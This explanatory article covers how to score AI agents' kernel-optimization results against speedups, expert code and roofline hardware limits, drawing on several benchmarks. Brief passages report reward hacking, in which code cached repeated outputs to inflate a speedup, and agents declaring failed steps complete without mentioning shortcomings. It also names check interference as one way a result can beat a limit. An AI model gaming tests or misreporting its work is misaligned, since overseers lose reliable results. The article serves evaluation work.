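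A score above 1 against a computed limit means that the limit, the timing or the kernel is wrong. The SOL formula also becomes erratic above 1. With a baseline of 1.25 milliseconds and a supposed limit of 1 millisecond, a result of 0.85 milliseconds scores 2.5, and a result of 0.75 leads to division by zero. Lin and colleagues audit such results instead of crediting them. Capping the score at 1 would hide the error, and averaging it in uncapped would let a faulty measurement offset poor results elsewhere.

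### Timing noise near the limit

As a kernel approaches its limit, the remaining gain can become smaller than the error in measuring it. A 1% timing error changes kernel B's ratio of optimum to result by about 0.01 but its gap-closed score by 0.04, because baseline and optimum are only 0.25 milliseconds apart. The same error changes kernel A's gap-closed score by 0.001. A strong baseline therefore makes the score less misleading but noisier. Lin and colleagues stop accepting submissions for a task once its baseline is close to the limit.

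The noise can be much larger than the gain being scored. Chen and colleagues reran the expert solutions of another benchmark, SWE-Perf, on four types of machine. The median change in runtime was 0.03%, while repeated measurements of the same task typically varied by 1.41 percentage points. Only 11 of the 140 solutions met the benchmark's own standard for a real improvement every time. A score that divides by the expert's gain would mostly be dividing by noise on such tasks.

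Repeating the measurement reduces random error but not a constant bias. If a clock adds 10% to every runtime, a speedup is still correct because the overseer timed both programs with the same clock. But a comparison with a computed limit will be off by 10%, because the limit was calculated rather than timed. *TileMaxSim* (2026) reports that the duration shown by a common profiling tool is about 1.6 times the real runtime, so a perfect kernel would appear to take about 60% longer than necessary. A measured limit can also be wrong. One of the paper's kernels moved data faster than the test program meant to measure the processor's peak rate.

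Budanaz and colleagues count a speedup only if a statistical test supports it, and otherwise set it to 1. This stops an agent from getting credit for lucky timings, although a real gain of 1% may need many repetitions to pass the test. They also found that agents' results vary far more than the timing measurements do. In 20 identical runs on one kernel, the same model's speedups ranged from 0.51 to 100. They estimate that a comparison using one run on each of 40 kernels can detect only speed differences of at least about 1.3 to 2 times.

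### Which score to use

| What the overseer wants to know | Score |
|---|---|
| How much faster is this than the old code? | Speedup |
| How much time will the whole workload save? | Total old runtime / total new runtime, weighted by use |
| How much faster could this result still get? | Result / optimum, calculated with both the limit and the best known result |
| How much of the possible speedup did the agent find? | Logarithmic gap closed |
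| Does this beat an already optimized kernel, and is it near the limit? | SOL score with a strong, recent baseline |
| How many tasks are good enough? | Share of tasks above a chosen ratio of optimum to result |
| Which agent did better on the same tasks? | Geometric mean speedup, with the success rate |

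## Comparing with compilers, libraries and expert code

A slow baseline distorts most of these scores, so the easiest check is to replace it with the fastest existing code for the task. The overseer runs this reference on the same machine and inputs as the agent's code, then divides the reference's runtime by the agent's. A ratio of 0.5 means the agent's code takes twice as long as code the overseer could have used instead. The agent's starting code no longer affects the score, because its runtime isn't in the ratio.

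A result that is worse than the reference can be improved, but beating the reference is only weak evidence that a result is near the optimum, because the reference may itself be far from it.

### Gains that shrank against a fair reference

By 2010, several papers had reported that graphics processors (GPUs) ran certain computations 10 to 1,000 times faster than ordinary processors (CPUs). In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) tested these claims on 14 kernels, including matrix multiplication, sorting and image filtering. After they tuned the code for both processors, the GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average.

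Lee and colleagues worked at Intel, which makes CPUs, so they had an interest in this result. The blogger mrb, in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, objected that they had compared a recent Intel processor with a two-year-old GPU. This weakens the figure of 2.5 as a comparison of the two kinds of hardware, but a newer GPU would have had to be 40 times as fast as the one they tested to support claims of a hundredfold gain. Intel's interest is useful here, since a reference should come from people who want it to be fast.

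McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015), in *Scalability! But at what COST?*, found a similar problem in systems that analyze large networks on many processor cores. Papers about these systems emphasized scalability, meaning how much faster a system runs as it gets more cores. Because this compares a system only with itself, a wasteful system can scale very well. In one example, removing unnecessary work made a system faster at every number of cores but made its scaling look worse.

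McSherry and colleagues wrote the simplest single-core programs they could think of, ran them on a laptop, and compared their running times with published times for the same data. The table gives times in seconds for a network of Twitter accounts with 1.5 billion links. One task ranks the accounts by their links, using 20 rounds of PageRank. The other finds which accounts are connected, directly or through other accounts.

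| Program | Cores | Ranking | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 128 | 857 | 1,784 |
| Giraph | 128 | 596 | 200 |
| GraphX | 128 | 419 | 251 |
| GraphLab | 128 | 249 | 242 |
| Simplest program | 1 | 300 | 153 |
| Improved program | 1 | 110 | 15 |

Only GraphLab beat the simplest program, and only on the ranking task. The improved programs beat all four systems. For the ranking, the improved program kept the data in memory and processed the links in an order that suits the processor's cache. Sorting them into that order takes another 179 seconds, which the table doesn't include. For the connections, it used union-find, a standard algorithm that reads the links once instead of repeatedly. The published times came from other machines, and McSherry and colleagues call the comparisons "neither perfect nor always fair", but these flaws can hardly explain why 128 cores took 13 times as long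 as one.

The connection task also shows that a reference can beat the agent's code and still greatly understate how much room for improvement remains. The simplest program beat every system in the table and could have seemed like a strong reference, but union-find was ten times faster.

### Four references for 99 Arm kernels

Huang and colleagues took the 99 kernels in KernelShift from four open-source projects and used each project's own optimized code as the reference. The projects ncnn and llama.cpp run image-recognition models and language models, respectively. SIMD Loops is a collection of short loops that Arm's engineers wrote by hand for Arm's vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. KleidiAI is Arm's library of hand-tuned machine-learning kernels. The main comparison uses the 79 kernels that have a reference for one Arm server processor.

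The agent starts from plain loops, which the compiler has already optimized at a high setting with vector instructions switched on. The table shows average speeds for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

| Source of the reference | Kernels | Reference / starting code | Agent / starting code | Agent / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ncnn | 23 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 2.57 |
| llama.cpp | 26 | 8.0 | 14.2 | 1.78 |
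| SIMD Loops | 24 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.56 |
| KleidiAI | 6 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 0.70 |

The agent had so much to gain on the KleidiAI kernels because the starting code was 28 times slower than Arm's.

The KleidiAI figure comes from only six kernels. The agent's code was faster than Arm's on two and slower on four, and the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.45 to 0.98. The same model scored 0.45 and 0.50 in two other harnesses (a harness is the software that gives a model its tools). None of the 14 combinations of model and harness matched Arm's code on average. We can therefore be fairly certain that the agents' code was slower than Arm's on such kernels, but we can't be certain how much slower.

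Across the 79 kernels, the agents' lead over the reference tended to be smaller when the reference was much faster than plain code without vector instructions (a rank correlation of −0.69). In llama.cpp, the reference for one normalization step is only 1.3 times as fast as plain code, and agents typically beat it by a factor of 6. For multiplications with compressed 4-bit weights, the references are 25 to 29 times as fast as plain code, and agents typically reached 0.57 to 0.69 of their speed.

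On 12 of the 79 kernels, the compiler's output for the starting code already ran faster than the reference, which was the project's own optimized version. An overseer can check for this with almost no effort by timing both versions before the agent begins. The compiler's settings also affect the agent's measured speedup. Turning off vectorization roughly halves the speed of the starting code for SIMD Loops, which would have nearly doubled the agent's speedup.

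Huang and colleagues also estimated a hardware limit for each kernel, the shortest time in which the processor could do the arithmetic and move the data. The agent's code was 2.57 times as fast as ncnn's and slower than KleidiAI's, but it came closer to the hardware limit on the KleidiAI kernels, where it reached 30% of the maximum speed, than on the ncnn kernels, where it reached 17%. This is because ncnn's own code reached only 7% of the maximum speed, while KleidiAI's reached 43%.

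The other 20 KleidiAI kernels use SME2, Arm's newer matrix instructions. For one matrix multiplication, the starting code ran at 0.004 times the speed of Arm's version. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's kernel reached 0.05, more than ten times the speed of the starting code but about a twentieth of the speed of Arm's. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.94 on the same task by using the matrix instructions, while DeepSeek's kernel used an older style of vector code.

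The pattern was similar when five models each tried six SME2 kernels three times. Opus used the matrix instructions in 15 of its 18 final versions and averaged 56% of the speed of Arm's code. DeepSeek used them in only one of its 18 and averaged 9%. Even without Arm's code, an overseer could have learned something by searching the compiled kernels for those instructions.

### How benchmarks bring in the expert

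Budanaz and colleagues list the baselines of 20 code optimization benchmarks, including their own. Ten include expert-written code, eight include optimized libraries but no expert-written code, and two use only sequential code.

KernelBench (Ouyang et al.) uses PyTorch as the baseline for 250 tasks. One task multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights, halves the result, adds up each row and scales the sums. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a kernel that does all of this in one pass, about three times as fast as PyTorch with or without its compiler. The kernel still does the full matrix multiplication, but adding up the weights first would give the same row sums, apart from rounding, with only a much smaller matrix-vector multiplication. Code from an expert who noticed this shortcut would have been a much harder reference to beat than PyTorch.

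*PERFOPT-Bench* scores agents by their speedup over deliberately slowed programs, which an AI system made by adapting open-source programs and inserting bottlenecks. An agent can therefore get a large speedup just by removing those bottlenecks. The main score doesn't compare the agent's result with a fast reference, though the original program would be a natural one. The benchmark uses a private optimized solution only to check that each task is feasible and to set its pass mark.

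Seven combinations of model and harness, tested in May 2026, had average speedups of 3.1 to 9.9. The combination with the highest average was not the fastest on any of the 12 tasks. It had no valid result on two tasks where no combination achieved a speedup above 2.3, so those tasks didn't lower its average. In a small follow-up, a second session continued from the first one's code and notes and improved all eight results the researchers tried. One speedup rose from 10.8 to 15.3, so the first session's result was well below the best achievable even though it was more than tenfold.

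Each task in GSO, SWE-fficiency and FormulaCode gives the agent a real software project as it stood before a developer made it faster, and the developer's change serves as the expert reference solution. This change shows that its speedup was possible, provided that others can reproduce it. Budanaz and colleagues cite an audit in which only 39 of GSO's 102 expert changes still had a clear effect when rerun. On SWE-fficiency, Claude Opus 4.6 beats the expert on just over half of the tasks.

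For FormulaCode, Sehgal and colleagues collected 957 such tasks and tested seven agents on a checked subset of 108. The experts' changes had an average speedup of 1.104, and the agents' averages were all lower, from 1.035 to 1.099. The models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

FormulaCode's main score is the agent's speedup minus the expert's, which can rank a result close to the expert's below one much further away. An agent with a speedup of 20 scores −2 if the expert's is 22, although its code takes only 10% longer to run than the expert's. An agent that gains nothing scores −1 if the expert doubles the speed, although its code takes twice as long as the expert's. Dividing one speedup by the other avoids this problem because it gives the ratio of the two runtimes.

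*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses the expert's speedup as a pass mark. In 18 of its 69 tasks, the agent gets a real library, such as the cryptography library BoringSSL, without its optimized kernels and has to speed up one family of kernels after another. The agent passes a step only if the output stays correct and the speedup exceeds a reference solution's. The pass marks range from 1.2, for a step in a molecular simulation program, to 37.6, for an error-correction decoder in 5G software. The median speedup of all correct results was 3.7, about three times the lowest pass mark and a tenth of the highest.

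In 88% of the failures on these steps, the agent's code produced correct output but didn't exceed the reference's speedup. To solve a task, an agent has to beat the reference at every one of the task's five to eight steps. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 45.8% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 34.7%. Gemini 4 Argon came next with 16.7%, and Grok 4.7 never succeeded.

The agents' own reports did not reliably show whether they had met the pass mark. In 52% of the steps they failed, agents declared the step complete and mentioned no shortcoming. This figure covers all 69 tasks, which also include work other than optimization.

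### How good is the expert?

The quality of expert code depends on its author's time and skill. On Hume's test, for example, the best human score in two hours was far behind the scores of programs that people and agents later wrote without that limit. KernelShift instead limited the agents, giving them 40 tool calls to compete with libraries that engineers can keep improving for years. On 19 kernels from ncnn and llama.cpp, Claude Sonnet 4.6's code was 23% to 25% faster after 100 calls than after 40. A library's age is also a poor guide to its quality. ncnn, from 2017, lost by the widest margin, while KleidiAI, from 2024, beat every agent on average.

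The expert may also have been solving a different problem. Huang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite 18 matrix multiplications that two language models use in llama.cpp. The new kernels were on average about 1.5 times as fast as llama.cpp's own, and the models processed prompts 1.30 to 1.57 times as fast with them. But each new kernel handles one fixed matrix size, while llama.cpp's code has to handle many. Anyone who runs those two models benefits from the speedup, but it doesn't show that the agent is a better engineer than llama.cpp's developers.

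ncnn's code was at a different disadvantage. It uses Arm's older Neon instructions, while the agent could also use newer ones that process twice as many numbers at a time on that processor. Some of the agent's lead of 2.57 probably comes from this.

In the benchmarks built from software history, the developer may have wanted only to fix a reported slowdown. The expert changes in FormulaCode edit 38 lines on average. A developer who stops once the slowdown is fixed leaves more improvements for an agent to find than one who keeps optimizing until no further change helps.

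To test whether experts have already found most of the gains, an overseer can give an agent the reference code as its starting point. A quick, large improvement shows that the reference was weak. If the agent fails to improve it, the result is less informative, because the agent may have missed something.

The variation between repeated runs is another hint of how much room for improvement remains. When Budanaz and colleagues repeated identical runs on a kernel whose PyTorch baseline already used the processor's cores in parallel, the speedups varied by only about 8% to 17%. They attribute the small variation to the baseline, which left the agents details to tune but no large restructuring to discover.

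Once agents beat the expert, a fixed reference no longer separates good results from excellent ones. In the 5G task, the largest speedup was 215 and no pass mark was above 37.6. That code was therefore at least 5.7 times as fast as the reference, yet it earned the same pass as code that barely beat the reference. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their reference solutions need not be the best achievable.

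A result far ahead of the expert also needs a check for reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended task better. While attacking an early version of their own tests, Zeng and colleagues reached a 194-fold speedup on an encryption function, compared with 38-fold for the reference. The code stored earlier outputs and returned them when inputs repeated. The tests now change the inputs on every timed call.

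If the result is valid, the overseer can make it the new reference. In KernelShift, GLM-5.3, using another harness, wrote kernels that ran 2.74 times as fast as ncnn's code and 1.95 times as fast as llama.cpp's. Claude Opus 4.8's kernels scored 2.57 against ncnn and 1.78 against llama.cpp, but would score 0.94 and 0.91 against GLM-5.3's kernels. Even the new reference may leave a lot of room for improvement, since GLM-5.3's ncnn kernels reached only 18.6% of the speed that the hardware limit allows.

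## Computing a limit from the hardware

An overseer can estimate how fast a task could run from the work the task requires and the rates at which the processor can do that work. The estimate requires no other program for comparison, and the overseer can make it before the agent writes any code. The usual method is the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson introduced in 2009.

### The roofline calculation

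1. Count the arithmetic operations the task needs.
2. Count the bytes that have to move between the processor and main memory, reading each input once and writing each output once.
3. Divide the operations by the processor's peak arithmetic rate, and the bytes by its peak memory bandwidth.
4. Take the longer of the two times.

limit = max(operations / arithmetic rate, bytes / bandwidth)

The limit is the longer time and not the sum, because a processor can calculate and move data at once.

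For example, NVIDIA lists a bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second for a machine with eight B200 data-center GPUs, or 8 per chip. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists an arithmetic rate of 36 petaflops for eight chips working on 16-bit numbers, or 4.5 per chip (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). That rate appears to apply only to sparse matrices, in which half the entries are zero and the chip skips them. For ordinary matrices the rate is half as high, 2.25 petaflops per chip. An overseer who used 4.5 would conclude that a perfect matrix multiplication took twice as long as it needed to.

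The table applies the calculation to two tasks that use 16-bit numbers. The first multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The second multiplies 16 rows by a matrix of that size, as a language model does when it generates the next word for 16 users at once.

| | 4,096 rows | 16 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 137 billion | 0.54 billion |
| Bytes | 101 million | 33.8 million |
| Arithmetic time | 61.1 µs | 0.24 µs |
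| Memory time | 12.6 µs | 4.2 µs |
| Limit | 61.1 µs | 4.2 µs |

In the first task, each of the 4,096² outputs takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about 2 × 4,096³ operations. The three matrices each hold 4,096² two-byte numbers. The second task needs 1/256 as many operations but still has to read the whole weight matrix, so it moves about a third as much data.

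Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task performs per byte moved. The B200 can do 2.25 × 10^15 operations in the time it takes to move 8 × 10^12 bytes, or 281 operations per byte. This figure is called the ridge point. Arithmetic limits tasks with a higher intensity, and memory limits tasks with a lower one. The first task has an intensity of 1,365 and the second about 16. With this weight matrix, the bottleneck changes from memory to arithmetic at about 326 rows.

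The limits depend on the chip and its clock speed. NVIDIA gives preliminary rates of 4 petaflops and 22 terabytes per second for its Rubin GPU, which would lower the two limits to 34 and 1.5 µs. *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell* (Chen and Patel, 2026) puts the B200's rate at 8,192 16-bit operations per cycle in each of its 148 active processing units. SOL-ExecBench locks the clock at 1,500 MHz to make timings repeatable, which reduces the B200's maximum rate to 1.82 petaflops and raises the limit for the large multiplication from 61 to 76 µs.

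### Which bytes to count

The calculation uses the bytes the task needs, which may be fewer than the bytes a program moves. Guo, Zadouri and Dao, in *Getting Memory-bound Kernels to Speed-of-Light*, describe two kernels for softmax, an operation that turns a row of numbers into probabilities. Their own kernel reads the input once and writes the output once. On an H100 GPU, it moves 3.01 of a possible 3.35 terabytes per second, so it is about 11% slower than the limit. The kernel from PyTorch's compiler also keeps the memory fully busy, but it reads the input twice, so it moves three bytes for every two the task needs and takes about 1.5 times as long.

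*CUDABench* would give both kernels about the same score. It uses a profiler to count each kernel's operations and the bytes it moves, then sets the kernel's performance ceiling from those counts. For a kernel limited by memory, the score reduces to the share of peak bandwidth in use, so an unnecessary second read does not lower it. The score measures how busy the hardware is, which is useful for finding a bottleneck.

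*CUDABench* reports a best result of 40.9%, from GPT-5.2, and interprets it to mean that about 60% of the GPU's capacity went unused. But that average counts incorrect kernels as 0. GPT-5.2's kernels were correct 79.8% of the time, so the correct ones averaged about 51%.

The byte count also depends on whether a program may fuse operations, that is, run several in one kernel. Separate kernels write each intermediate result to main memory and read it back, while a fused kernel can keep it on the chip. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two small matrix multiplications in a row. As separate kernels, they move 2.03 megabytes and take at least 1.00 µs on an H100, with memory as the bottleneck. Fusing them cuts the data moved to 0.99 megabytes and the minimum time to 0.82 µs, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

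A fused kernel could take less than 1.00 µs, so that figure is a limit on this task only if the rules forbid fusing. An overseer who adds up the limits of the separate operations will often set the overall limit too high.

### When the data doesn't fit on the chip

A program can read each input just once only if the processor can keep each number until it has finished with it. If the chip's fast memory is too small, the program has to read some numbers again, so the true minimum is higher than the simple count.

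Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, modeled the movement of data between fast and slow memory as a game played with pebbles on a diagram of the computation. A red pebble marks a value in fast memory, which holds only S values, and a blue pebble marks a value in slow memory. The player can compute a value only when all its inputs have red pebbles, and tries to finish with as few loads and stores as possible.

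Their proof divides any complete game into stretches of S transfers. During one stretch, the player can use at most 2S values from outside it: the S already in fast memory and the S that the transfers could bring in. If 2S values can support only a limited amount of computation, the whole game needs a minimum number of stretches, and therefore of transfers. For multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in the ordinary way, the number of transfers grows at least in proportion to n³/√S.

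A proportion isn't enough to calculate a runtime. As *Automated Derivation of Parametric Data Movement Lower Bounds for Affine Programs* (2019) points out, a roofline needs the constant too. Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2017), in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*, supplied it. If the fast memory holds M numbers, the program must make at least

2n³/√M − 3M

reads and writes. The argument starts from a stretch with R reads, which gives the program at most M + R numbers to work with. A geometric inequality shows that these can support at most ((M + R)/3)^(3/2) multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). Setting R to 2M gives the strongest bound for large matrices, at most M^(3/2) multiply-adds for every 2M reads. Since the task has n³ multiply-adds, the leading term is 2n³/√M.

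A program can come very close to this minimum. It keeps a block of the output, about √M by √M, in fast memory and reads matching pieces of one column and one row of the inputs. Each piece has about √M numbers, so 2√M reads are enough for M multiply-adds. *Red-blue pebbling revisited* (2019) gives a schedule within 0.03% of the minimum for 10 megabytes of fast memory.

For the 4,096-row multiplication on a B200, the bound gives:

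| Fast memory | Least data moved | Memory time | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 101 MB | 12.6 µs | 61.1 µs |
| 2 MB | 262 MB | 32.8 µs | 61.1 µs |
| 128 KB | 1,073 MB | 134 µs | 134 µs |

Memory would become the bottleneck if the chip had less than about 0.6 megabytes of fast memory. Large GPUs have tens of megabytes, so for this task the simple calculation was already right.

Most operations have no such formula. *Mind the Gap* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues) introduced Orojenesis, a method that finds the minimum by search. It models the chip as one buffer and one large memory, then tries every way of dividing the computation's loops into blocks. For each one, it records how much buffer space the blocks need and how much data they move. The best results form a curve showing the least data movement found for each buffer size. The simplified model makes an exhaustive search practical,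 but the curve is a limit only for programs that divide the work in one of the ways tried.

Huang, Tsai and colleagues also measured a 4,096-row multiplication on an older GPU, the A100, and found that it moved 6.5 times as much data from main memory as the simple count requires. Some of the excess came from limited space on the chip and some from how the kernel used that space, so an overseer can't use the measured traffic as a limit.

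### Advertised and measured rates

Real kernels may be unable to reach the advertised rates. Chen and Patel found that one common way of copying data on the B200 levels off at about 6.6 terabytes per second instead of the advertised 8. Kernels typically have between one and four matrix instructions in progress at once, and with four, the matrix units reached at most 78% to 80% of their advertised rate. They came close to the full rate with hundreds in progress.

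At 6.6 terabytes per second, the 16-row task takes at least 5.1 µs instead of 4.2. This is a more realistic target but a less certain limit, because another program may move the data faster, as one of the kernels in *TileMaxSim* did. Both times are worth calculating, since the advertised rate gives the limit and the measured rate gives an estimate of what a good kernel can reach.

### SOLAR: limits from PyTorch code

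Counting by hand is slow and error-prone for hundreds of tasks. NVIDIA's SOLAR does it automatically from a task's PyTorch code. Lin and colleagues describe the version they used for SOL-ExecBench. Their example, taken from the language model Jamba, multiplies two arrays and adds a third to the result.

SOLAR first runs the code and records a graph of its operations and the sizes of their arrays. It then rewrites each operation in index notation, which names every dimension with a letter. The multiplication becomes ACB, BH → ACH. B is missing from the result, so the operation sums over it. The product of the sizes of A, B, C and H is the number of multiply-adds, and the letters of each array give its size in memory. SOLAR has a table of conversions for known operations. For a new operation, a language model writes the conversion, and SOLAR compares the conversion's output with the original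 operation's before adding the conversion to the table.

The last stage is the roofline calculation. The fused Jamba example moves about 126 megabytes, and arithmetic sets its limit at 0.06 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues give its intensity as 427, which fits that limit only if each multiply-add counts as one operation, whereas advertised rates count it as two. Mixing the two conventions would make the arithmetic time wrong by a factor of two.

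In the newer version, a language model translates the whole program into a restricted form of Python. SOLAR runs the translation, checks that its outputs match the original's, and derives the index notation by fixed rules. Huang, Damani and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the limits directly. It was right on 224 of 270 KernelBench problems, but on only 19 of the 50 that combine many operations into part of a model. Of its 46 wrong answers, 20 were off by more than a factor of ten.

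SOLAR's main weakness is that it uses the shapes of arrays but not their values. For example, one KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix. For *n* × *n* matrices, the shapes imply about 2n³ operations, but scaling each row takes only n². The computed limit is then far too high, and a valid kernel could beat it. The order of operations can also matter. For a chain of four arrays from a DeepSeek model, the best order needs about half as many operations as working from left to right.

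Other errors make the limit too low. A chip may slow down to stay within its power or temperature range, in which case no kernel can reach the rate in the formula. Checking outputs doesn't rule out a bad translation, since the test inputs may miss a case where it differs from the original.

### Speedup and distance on 235 problems

SOL-ExecBench, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, applies these limits to code from real AI models. Lin and colleagues had a language model extract 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 models, then selected 235 as problems for the public benchmark. Of these, 94 are single operations, 82 are longer sequences, 33 use low-precision numbers, and 26 come from an existing benchmark of inference kernels. Most problems have about 16 input sizes, and each size has its own limit.

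The agents that produced the official baselines worked in rounds, each on a fixed budget of time and money. Agents in the same round worked independently, and the next group could build on any valid solution found so far. They could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, while people who submit to the benchmark can also write lower-level GPU code. This difference probably explains part of *CompoundingKernel*'s lead over these baselines.

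The agents' median SOL score, measured against the original PyTorch code, was 0.732, which corresponds to closing 63% of the gap between that code's runtime and the limit. A kernel with this score takes about 2.4 times as long as its limit if it runs 2 times as fast as the original code, but about 13 times as long as its limit if it runs 2.6 times as fast.

Across all problems and input sizes, Lin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between the speedup over PyTorch and the distance from the limit, both on logarithmic scales. Some kernels were ten times faster than PyTorch and still more than ten times slower than the limit. But speedup had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of the gap closed. These findings may seem to conflict, since closing the gap ought to mean getting close to the limit. Four invented kernels show how both can be true:

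| Baseline / limit | Result / limit | Speedup | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 20 | 2 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 0.81 |

Speedup and distance have a correlation of exactly zero here, because each speedup occurs once at a distance of 2 and once at 20. Speedup and gap closed have a correlation of 0.90. With h for the baseline's runtime divided by the limit and s for the speedup,

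gap closed = (1 − 1/s) × h / (h − 1)

When the baseline is far from the limit, the last factor is close to 1 and the gap closed depends almost entirely on the speedup. The correlation of 0.81 is therefore mostly a consequence of the formula. The correlation of 0.10 reflects the tasks themselves, since results that ended ten times further from the limit had, on average, also started about ten times further away.

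Lin and colleagues also report that kernels with a speedup of 3 closed from less than 0.2 to more than 0.8 of the gap. The low end can't be right under their own definition, because a kernel with a speedup of 3 must close at least 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, of the gap. Kernels with the same speedup do differ in how much of the gap they close, but by much less than the paper reports.

### Why a loose limit makes a good result look poor

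A limit is loose if even the best possible program is well above it. The distance an overseer can calculate is the product of two ratios:

result / limit = (result / optimum) × (optimum / limit)

The agent is responsible only for the first ratio. If the optimum is three times the limit, a perfect kernel looks three times too slow. The overseer may reject it, or run a long search for an improvement that doesn't exist.

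Suppose an agent's kernel for the 16-row task takes 5.2 µs. That is 23% slower than the limit calculated from the advertised bandwidth, but only about 1% slower than the estimate from the measured bandwidth. The difference can be much larger. On KernelBench's single operations, Huang, Damani and colleagues found that PyTorch took on average 4.3 times as long as a limit that assumed unlimited on-chip memory. Changing only the limit, to account for the chip's real capacity, lowered the ratio to 1.9. On short sequences of operations, the same change lowered it from 21.6 to 10.5.

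Looseness also makes comparisons between tasks unreliable. A kernel whose runtime is three times a loose limit may be optimal, while one at 1.5 times a tight limit could still become 1.5 times faster. Ranking an agent's results by distance and sending the worst back for more work would waste effort on the tasks with the loosest limits.

A valid limit can only overstate the headroom, so a kernel within 10% of its limit is also within 10% of the optimum. When the distance is large, the overseer needs a faster program or a tighter limit to find out how much improvement is possible. On SOL-ExecBench's tasks, SOLAR's limits imply average headroom of 10 to 36 times, depending on the category. *CompoundingKernel*'s speedups show that some of the headroom above the official baselines was achievable, but nobody knows how much of the rest is.

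## When a result beats the computed limit

No valid kernel can beat a correct limit, but agents now often write kernels that beat the limit an overseer has computed. In one test from November 2026, 118 of 738 accepted kernels did so. This has four likely explanations, and the right response depends on which one is true.

| Explanation | Should the overseer accept the result? |
|---|---|
| The limit rests on a mistaken count or rate | Yes, and correct the limit |
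| The agent used an algorithm or number format that the limit didn't allow for | Yes, if the task permits it, and recalculate the limit |
| The kernel relies on a peculiarity of the test inputs | Only if the inputs in real use share it |
| The timing or the correctness check failed, by accident or because the agent interfered | No |

A limit can be wrong because of a simple mistake, such as using half the processor's real peak rate, or because the task is badly designed. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how the evaluation group METR filtered out 43 of the benchmark's original tasks, some of which reduced to a constant. For example, the mean of *n* softmax outputs is always 1/*n* because the outputs add up to 1. A kernel that returns 1/*n* without reading the input is correct, and it beats any limit that includes the time to read the input.

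### How the Omokage researchers set their limits

The November test is *Omokage*, the study of 28 models and 30 kernels by Zhang and colleagues at the Japanese research institute RIKEN. The kernels came from PolyBench, a standard collection of short numerical programs. Each agent received ordinary C code for a CPU and had to rewrite it for NVIDIA's B300 GPU. The agents had no network access and could not see the final tests. Each model tried each kernel once.

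Claude Fable 5.0 and GPT-6 Astra drafted the limits and reviewed each other's roofline calculations until they agreed. Three researchers then checked ten kernels each and flagged 13 possible errors. The paper's main author rechecked these and revised 9 of the 30 limits.

Some revisions lowered the number of operations, because the AI models had counted the work in the supplied code instead of the least work that gives the same answer. For example, multiplying four matrices takes 1.416 trillion operations in the code's order and 1.381 trillion in the most efficient order. On the 24 kernels that don't involve time steps, 21 limits stayed the same and the other three changed by at most 5.5%.

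The AI models' limits were much further from the researchers' on the six kernels that simulate a process over time, such as heat spreading through a block. A kernel of this kind holds a grid of numbers and repeatedly updates each number from its neighbors. The AI models assumed that the grid has to move between the processor and main memory only once in the whole run. The researchers assumed that it moves again on every pass, because it is too large to stay on the chip. For jacobi-1d, a one-dimensional kernel, we can compare the two limits by the time they allow per number for two passes:

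AI models' limit: 6 operations / 75 trillion per second = 0.08 picoseconds

researchers' limit: 16 bytes / 7.7 trillion per second = 2.08 picoseconds

The revision raised the limit 26-fold. The new limit is a better standard for ordinary programs, but a program can beat it by loading part of the grid and advancing that part several steps before writing it back. Zhang and colleagues knew this when they chose the rule. In their test, 37 kernels beat the limit this way, by up to a factor of 12. The kernel that beat it by the most, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote for jacobi-1d, would still have taken 2.2 times as long as the AI models' original limit.

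### Kernels above the limit

Among kernels that passed the tests, Gemini 4 Neon's ran at a geometric mean of 2.0 times the speed the limit allows, and Claude Opus 5.5's at 1.6 times. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, reached 0.32 times.

Neon's lead comes from changing the algorithm on a few tasks. On the 24 kernels where no model did this, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.61 and Neon 1.36. One of Neon's kernels ran at 201 times the speed the limit allows. That result alone raises the geometric mean over 30 kernels by about 19% compared with a result exactly at the limit.

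| How the kernel beat the limit | Number of kernels |
|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 66 |
| Reuse of data across time steps | 37 |
| A different algorithm | 15 |

The limits were based on the assumption that a kernel working with 32-bit numbers would do its arithmetic on the GPU's general-purpose units, which do 75 trillion operations per second. The same chip has matrix units that do 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A program can use them without losing much accuracy by splitting each 32-bit number into several 16-bit pieces, multiplying the pieces and adding up the products. NVIDIA's matrix library has a version that uses three pieces per number, so each multiplication takes nine products. This reduces the effective rate to 250 trillion operations per second, which is still 3.3 times the rate used in the limits.

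An overseer can use that figure to judge the kernels again. On the tasks where no model changed the algorithm, eight of Neon's kernels beat the limit by calling the library in a narrower format, and they averaged 2.3 times the speed the limit allows. If all eight used the nine-product method, they reached about 70% of the speed that method permits. Opus 5.5 wrote its own code for the matrix units and averaged 4.6 times the limit on ten kernels. A kernel that beats the limit by a factor of two is therefore not necessarily close to the optimum.

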